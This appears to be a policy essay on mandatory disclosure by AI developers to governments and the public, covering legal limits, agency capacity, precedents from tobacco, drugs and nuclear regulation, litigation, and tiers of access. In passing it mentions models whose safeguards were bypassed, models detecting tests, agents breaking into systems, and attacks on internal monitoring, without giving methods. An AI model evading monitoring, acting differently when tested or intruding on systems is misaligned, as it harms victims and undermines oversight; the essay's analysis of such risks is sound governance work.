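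A developer's lawyers would probably also ask whether a report could help someone sue the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, whereas ARI rejects any immunity from ordinary state law. A compromise would bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources. The developer would then lose less by reporting, and people it harmed could still sue.

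Requiring developers to test their models helps only if the tests are good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan for federal rules relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a system of certified assessors that don't yet exist. This seems a good reason to phase in requirements that depend on new tests, but governments can already ask for incident reports, lists of internal models and records of who reviewed what.

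Those reports will still be hard to use if the law is vague about what companies must report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions might lead companies to report everything to avoid punishment for omissions, or to report too little if they fear that legal protections won't cover a report.

### Can the US government compel this speech?

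The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to compel speech, so a company could challenge a disclosure duty in court.

Courts have long allowed many compulsory disclosures of facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to a requirement that a lawyer's advertisements include factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of the service. Opinions are harder to compel. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court objected that the law made businesses "opine" on potential harm, and it wasn't persuaded that keeping the reports confidential solved this.

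Much of what governments want from AI developers is also opinion. A company that has to explain why its tests are sufficient, as ARI proposes, is closer to the position of the businesses in California than one that has to report a fact, such as how many break-ins it has found.

However, the California case was partly about which content children might see, so the reports would have led companies to judge other people's speech. Reports about hacking or the security of model weights don't involve such judgments, and courts may treat them more like the safety reports that other industries have filed for decades. Legislators could reduce the risk further by demanding logs, figures and existing documents, and having the agency write its own assessment. This would also improve accuracy, since logs are harder for a company to slant than an essay.

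### Who would read the reports

The fourth premise holds only if the government can understand what it receives and act on it. There are some signs that the American government would try. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, on the case in which Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications. He said officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

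Thousands of reports would be much harder to handle than one publicised case. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Fladgate. If a disclosure duty brought in 20,000 reports a year and an official spent two hours reading each, the work would occupy about 24 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, these staff would cost nearly half of CAISI's current $10 million budget, and they would have no time left to test models.

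The remedies are a larger budget and a threshold that excludes trivial incidents. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and the House draft described by Transformer would provide $100 million. Developers could also contribute to the budget. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies more than $4 million to review a new drug application that contains clinical data.

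Even with more money, governments won't quickly gain staff who understand frontier models, especially if past work for a developer can disqualify someone from a government job. ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. It proposes later letting accredited private firms do some of the work, while the government still judges whether a developer's safety framework is adequate.

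Legislators can require disclosure before an agency has the staff to analyze the reports, because the reports can be useful later. If a developer files its review figures every quarter from now on, a better-staffed agency could examine two years of them in 2029. A developer that was never required to keep the figures may not have them.

### Information as leverage

Officials might also use what they learn to punish or pressure a developer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a test of how real this danger is.

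On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give the Pentagon unlimited use of its models. The label is normally used for firms with ties to China. A military buyer can legitimately avoid suppliers whose conditions might interfere with its work, but it can do so by buying from someone else. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours, so the label looks more like a punishment.

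The case shows that officials will sometimes use their power against a developer that resists them. It is weaker evidence about reporting duties, because the Pentagon didn't need an incident report or a secret test result to apply the label, and a government with no reporting law could have done the same. Anthropic also continued to share its models with CAISI for testing after the designation.

A reporting duty would still give hostile officials more information to use against developers. The government would hold a file of each developer's admitted failures, and an official who wanted to exclude a company could cite the worst failure in its file. The June 2026 export restriction is closer to this danger, since officials acted on information about a particular jailbreak. A company that expects such treatment may write its reports to reveal as little as possible.

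The present system also gives officials a lot of discretion. The White House decided not to publish the rules for voluntary reviews, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticising the reviews as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A statute that lists the required reports would at least let a company show that it had complied.

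The law could also limit what officials may do with the reports. The Institute for Progress supports transparency legislation but warns against a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Under ARI's proposal, only senior officials in named offices could halt a model in an emergency, and the halt would end after 72 hours unless they asked a court for more time. Anthropic's draft bill is stricter, according to Truthout, which cites Politico. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, federal judges would have to order it, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

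Keeping the reports away from officials who buy AI for the government would also help. But O'Brien and colleagues want reports to reach every agency that can defend against the danger, including the Pentagon, which also buys AI. Congress could allow an agency to use a report to repair its systems but not to choose suppliers. It would be hard to prove that an official broke such a rule, so this objection to mandatory reporting remains serious even with good safeguards.

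### Trade secrets, leaks and the balance of costs

Developers worry that reports will reveal their methods to competitors. American law already offers some protection. The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised by law to keep confidential. In 2002, a federal appeals court also limited compulsory disclosure when it struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state each brand's ingredients, because the state could then publish them.

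Most useful reports don't need to contain trade secrets. Under the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, a safety incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour but not the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. Competitors could still learn something from a figure such as the share of research that a company has automated, so ARI's proposal would keep most filings confidential.

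Leaks to foreign governments worry officials as well as companies. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A collection of reports on every developer's unfixed weaknesses would also be an obvious target.

Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights and so has more extensive access to frontier models than the American government. If he is right, keeping American officials uninformed wouldn't protect much. But a detailed report might show a spy which parts of a company's monitoring don't work, which stolen weights wouldn't reveal. The government should therefore not collect working attacks or copies of the weights unless it needs them. Inspectors could examine the most sensitive records at the company and take away only their conclusions.

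Whether mandatory disclosure is worth its cost depends largely on how much it would reduce the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose it costs $200 million a year, half for the agency and half for the companies. It would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If it prevented only $1 billion disasters, it would have to lower the annual chance of one by 20 points, which is hardly plausible. The argument for mandatory disclosure is therefore much stronger for dangers that could kill thousands of people than for ordinary break-ins.

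This estimate leaves out the cost of delay. If reports led officials to hold back harmless models for months, the delay could easily cost more than $200 million. But earlier warnings to victims and better-informed policy would bring benefits even in years without a disaster.

### Tobacco: research the government never saw

The tobacco industry is a common comparison because its companies hid knowledge about their product from the government. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The company and its British parent considered giving their nicotine research to the US Surgeon General's advisers but withheld it. The Surgeon General's 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the office didn't declare nicotine addictive until 1988.

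This supports the first two premises, since the information was relevant and the companies didn't volunteer it. It supports the fourth less. The 1964 report had already concluded, from published research, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress responded with a warning label, and the FDA didn't gain authority to regulate cigarettes until 2009. More information might not have made a reluctant government act much faster.

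Some differences between AI developers and tobacco companies weaken the case for mandatory disclosure, and others strengthen it. The leading AI developers publish some alarming results and often don't know how dangerous their models are, so a duty to hand over hidden research would uncover less than it would have from tobacco companies. But outsiders could study millions of smokers without the industry's help, and they have no equivalent way to study a model that only its developer uses. Waiting for enough victims to prove the danger would also be a terrible method if the danger is a pandemic.

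### Drugs and nuclear power: regulators who see first

Drug regulation is a useful guide to what compulsory disclosure can achieve. An American company must send the FDA its plans and safety data at least 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people. To sell the drug, it must then submit its trial results, including unfavorable ones.

Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 how much the FDA learns from mandatory disclosure. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the agency, it considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful, and three appeared as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA knew the figure was 51%.

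The FDA gets complete trial results partly because it can refuse to let a company sell its drug. Most of the AI proposals would require developers to report information without giving the government a similar power to block a model's release, so they would depend more on inspections and fines. The FDA also has accepted ways to measure whether a treatment works, and a drug stays the same after approval. AI tests are less reliable, a model may detect that it is being tested, and its developer may retrain it soon afterwards.

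Nuclear regulators come closer to continuous access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and operators must notify it within an hour of declaring an emergency. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor's manufacturer and the commission both investigated, but neither gave other plants a clear warning. Eighteen months later, a similar failure and the same mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A government that collects AI incident reports would need someone whose job is to warn the other developers.

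An AI developer can use a model in its own research as soon as training ends, or even before, whereas a reactor can't supply customers with power until it is licensed and a drug company can't treat patients with a new drug until it is approved. Dario Amodei's outline for legislation of 30 November 2026 would limit this use. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline includes compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Even the shorter wait is longer than the 42 days for which Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement.

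## The argument for disclosure to civil society and the public

A government could receive every report described in these proposals and publish none of them. Researchers, journalists, courts and voters would then know no more than before, so disclosure to the public needs a separate argument.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but the centre kept testing models internally.

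### The unpublished framework

The White House's framework for voluntary reviews of models before release is a bigger example. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would get the framework's details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, but he was not required to.

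Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Later that month, the government released 132 pages of records. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the records reveal the framework only "very partly".

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records covered by a narrower request, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records: the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government cited grounds including national security and the companies' confidential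 customer lists, and said it couldn't release even part of any record.

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's account of the case, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The claim about companies seems too strong, since the reviews are voluntary and the order behind them does not authorise licensing. But the 28 messages suggest that officials do approve the customers who get a model early.

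Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts may have to stay secret but asked him to make the standards, requirements and structure public.

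Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less critical of the secrecy. It suggests that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give officials a head start on new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. However, that head start comes from early access to the model, so publishing the rules for the reviews wouldn't remove it.

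The argument for telling the public has four premises:

1. Governments make mistakes, or side with companies, unless others can check them.
2. Independent researchers find faults that developers and agencies miss.
3. People exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it.
4. It is possible to separate dangerous details from the rest.

Each of the first three is a reason to disclose by itself, so the argument can still hold if one of them fails, but not if the fourth does.

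### Can anyone else check the government?

There is good evidence that governments make mistakes about AI, or at least decide for poor reasons. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export restriction, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president. CAISI has since become less independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

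The evidence that the government sides with the companies is weaker. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework known only to the largest developers could help them keep out smaller ones. That could happen, but the same administration switched off two of Anthropic's models.

Congress could oversee the executive branch without any public disclosure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents. This would help, but members of Congress would still depend on the department to report incidents, and voters couldn't judge whether Congress had acted on the information. The public needs to know at least how many reviews took place and how they ended.

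### What outsiders find

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days, after government testers and others had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. Government testers also differ from each other. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in confidence, but a country that relied on a single tester would probably miss many vulnerabilities.

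Outside testing can also help estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose a developer knows of 40 weaknesses in a model. Outsiders working independently find 20, of which 10 are already on the developer's list. The developer knew about half of what the outsiders found, so it may know about half of all the weaknesses, or 40 out of 80. Together they have found 50, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the weaknesses that are easiest to spot.

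Only someone who can see both lists can do this calculation. The Amazon researchers and government testers also found the model's faults by working with the model directly, not by reading a published report. This premise therefore supports giving qualified researchers access more than it supports publishing everything.

Independent researchers may also neglect high-stakes subjects. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Strauss and colleagues stress that outsiders lack usage logs and incident data. This probably explains part of the universities' low share, though academic fashions also influence what researchers study.

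### Who has a claim to know

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals for a public database. The idea was that people who live next to a factory should know what comes out of it, even if officials think the amount is safe.

The case for disclosure is strongest when people can act on the information. A hospital that learns an AI agent has been in its network can change its passwords. Someone who learns that an unreleased model might help make a pathogen can do little except vote or campaign. To do that, they need to know roughly how large the danger is, how sure the company is and who is responsible for controlling it, but not which pathogen is involved.

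Most people will rely on somebody else's judgement anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI developers to banks, whose customers don't audit the accounts but know that their bank has to meet strong standards. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public can't know even this about AI developers under the White House framework, because nobody outside can examine the quality of the tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues that an official evaluation is meant to give people a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation can't do.

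A claim to know has limits, because other people have a claim not to be put in danger by what gets published.

### Separating the dangerous details

American chemical plants also had to describe their worst possible accidents. In 1999 Congress restricted access to these descriptions, because they might help terrorists choose a target. The public can still read them in federal reading rooms and take notes, but can't take copies. The ordinary figures on toxic releases stayed public.

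De Mooy gives the closer example of American export controls, which have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could likewise publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and keep the tests secret. This seems right for broad categories, but publishing an exact threshold would be riskier for AI than for encryption, because a developer could train a model to score just below the limit, while nobody can disguise the length of a key.

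Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose a company publishes that its staff read 5% of its agents' sessions. Readers later learn from an incident report that staff read every session involving the model weights, and from a third document that these sessions are 4% of the total. They can now work out that staff read only about 1% of the other sessions. Whoever approves a publication therefore has to consider what is already public.

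Anderljung and colleagues add that information about a model's training methods, size or abilities can help others build a similar one. Just knowing that something is possible saves an attacker from wasting time on things that aren't. The American agencies struck a sensible balance in December when they announced the encryption weakness without naming the method.

### Competition, misreadings and long documents

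News of a competitor's progress can speed up the whole industry. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on automating its research and would gain $5 billion if the project worked. If it puts the chance of success at 10%, the expected gain is $500 million, so it doesn't invest. If it then reads that a competitor has succeeded and raises its estimate to 40%, the expected gain rises to $2 billion, so it invests.

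Charnock and colleagues are particularly worried about this for computing power, since competitors may respond if they see a company suddenly devote more of it to its own research. They suggest publishing only rough or normalised figures. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced how much of their research AI now does, so they can hardly object to disclosing similar facts on competitive grounds. Disclosure can also slow a race, because a company that learns its competitor has paused has less reason to hurry.

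The public may also misread technical results. Suppose one company searches 10 million sessions and reports 40 incidents, while another searches 100,000 and reports one. Journalists will probably report that the first company has 40 times as many incidents, although its rate is less than half the other's. A company that expects this has a reason to search less. The best answer is to make every company publish how many sessions it searched and how. Secrecy doesn't prevent misreadings. False rumours about RSA encryption spread in November, when Anthropic had told the government about its findings but not the public.

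A 244-page system card can be useful even though few people will read it. If 200 people do, and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular contradiction, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will notice it. That person can then tell everyone else. Customers and voters still need a short summary with the same headings for every company, or developers could hide bad news deep in the full document.

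### Suing an AI company

Public information matters a great deal to people who go to court. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a small clinic's computers and deletes its appointments. If the clinic sues, it faces all seven sources of asymmetry listed in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*:

| Source of asymmetry | What the clinic lacks |
|---|---|
| Model | The version that broke in, to test whether it would do so again |
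| Data | The training examples that may have taught it to attack |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions and of what staff knew about the danger |
| Logs | The record of what the agent did and what instructions it had |
| Expertise | Somebody who can interpret all this and answer the company's experts |
| Computing power | Enough hardware to run the tests |
| Infrastructure | The software tools that make such tests practical |

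A court can order the company to hand over its logs, but the clinic first has to show why it needs them, which is hard without having seen them. The company can also object that the logs contain trade secrets. *Barriers to Evidence* calls this the "privatization of proof", because a private company can demand a justification that the clinic could find only in the company's own records.

TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, shows how hard it can be to obtain disclosure. In 24 proceedings, one side sought the program's source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of these cases, a California court thought the published descriptions and studies were enough, although most of this evidence came from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in the program.

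A New Jersey court decided the other way in 2021, partly because of a problem found in a similar program called FST. A judge in an earlier, unrelated case had ordered the release of FST's source code, and an audit then found that the program left out certain data, which exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have discovered this omission from the published method. The New Jersey defendant could not have used the finding if it had been reported confidentially to a regulator instead of made public.

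*Barriers to Evidence* finds that companies have often settled when courts forced them to disclose clear flaws. The person who sued gets paid, but the next person to sue may have to build a case from nothing.

A company's published promises can also help people bring claims against it. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, was sued over a program said to have wrongly denied care to elderly patients. The company argued that the program was only a guide for doctors, but a court let part of the patients' case continue because the company's policies had promised that doctors would make these decisions. If an AI developer publishes the uses it forbids for its models, people may have a similar basis for a claim.

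Access can be expensive and unreliable even after a court allows it. In the New York Times' copyright case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for searching its training data. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours on the search when the programs and results stored on one machine disappeared, and each side blames the other for the loss.

*Barriers to Evidence* proposes a test in three steps for judges. The judge asks whether the claimant can already prove the case, and whether it could do so with everything the company has. If more access would make the difference, the judge compares

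benefit of the requested access / risk of the requested access

with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce what the claimant complains about. If the request does at least as well, the company may still offer a safer alternative that is equally useful, such as a supervised search instead of a copy of the data.

In the clinic's case, the minimum might be permission to run the agent. Say this is worth $200,000 to the clinic and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $50,000, a ratio of 4. The logs are worth $600,000 with an expected loss of $100,000, a ratio of 6, so the clinic gets them. The model files might be worth $1 million, but the expected loss is $50 million, so the clinic doesn't get those.

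Oddly, though, the test makes access to the logs depend on the risk of running the agent. If that risk were only $1,000, the minimum ratio would be 200 and the clinic would lose its claim to the logs, even though the logs' own value and risk hadn't changed. A judge would do better to approve any request whose benefit clearly exceeds its risk. Judges also can't order the release of records that don't exist, so the law should require developers to keep the logs and the version of the model after an incident.

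None of this helps a clinic that doesn't know an AI agent was responsible. If the developer sent it a notice with the date and a description of what happened, the clinic would know whom to sue and what to ask for.

### What to disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues sort the information developers should disclose about internally deployed models into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk | How to reduce the risk |
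|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; how internal models differ from public ones; computing power they use | Shows how fast AI is progressing inside the company | Reveals strategy; competitors speed up | Delay publication or give rough figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models run unsteered; share of training changes that experts review | Shows how serious an accident could be | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | Publish a general description |
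| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misalignment | Lets experts find weaknesses | Shows attackers where to look | Redact the public version and send the rest securely |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; responses to alarming behaviour | Shows whether anyone is in control | Embarrasses the company; gives competitors with similar faults an excuse | Publish summaries and allow confidential reviews |

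They would start with four disclosures that they think would place little burden on companies: which alarming behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, which safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Developers would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

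Charnock and colleagues admit that a report like this is hard to verify from outside, but they point to an encouraging precedent. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Competing companies are evidently willing to show the same outside organization things they wouldn't publish.

### Who should receive what

Charnock and colleagues leave the exact division between public and confidential reports to future work. Six items show how it could be done with three groups of recipients:

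| Item | Category | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of internal models that the company forbids | Governance | The public | Staff and journalists can notice violations, and the list hardly helps an attacker |
| Share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Usage | The public | People can compare companies, and a rounded figure doesn't show which changes go unreviewed |
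| Results of attacks on the internal monitoring | Safety mitigations | Accredited researchers and auditors | They need the details to judge the monitoring, but attackers and misaligned models could use them too |
| Session logs of internal agents | Usage | Accredited researchers and auditors | The logs may contain incidents that nobody has noticed, along with trade secrets and personal data |
| How a new attack works, before any defence exists | Capabilities | The government only | Officials can organise repairs, and every additional reader could leak it |
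| Share of computing power that goes to internal models | Capabilities | The government only | Competitors might speed up, and an auditor may later work for one of them |

The number of readers matters as much for keeping secrets as for finding contradictions. If each person who knows about an unrepaired weakness has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200.

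Computing power is the most debatable item, since Charnock and colleagues would also allow third parties to see it under a confidentiality agreement. The government could publish an average for the whole industry. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own, but with six, each could work out only the average of the other five.

Information shouldn't stay in the most restricted group forever. Once the affected organisations have repaired a weakness, researchers and, in most cases, the public can study the attack. Officials who want to keep it secret for longer should have to give a reason and a date when the secrecy will end.

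Letting only the government hold secrets also brings back the problem of unchecked officials. De Mooy proposes that the public get at least yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, plus prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. If officials failed to report, someone would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. These disclosures would not reveal how an attack works.

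The choice of researchers and auditors is just as important. Anderljung and colleagues suggest vetting them for expertise, independence and the ability to keep dangerous information secret, and protecting them from lawsuits over honest work. They also warn that whoever controls access can effectively veto the scrutiny. A developer could use that power to exclude its critics, and so could a White House in a dispute with one company and on good terms with another. An independent body should therefore choose the researchers and auditors, publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.
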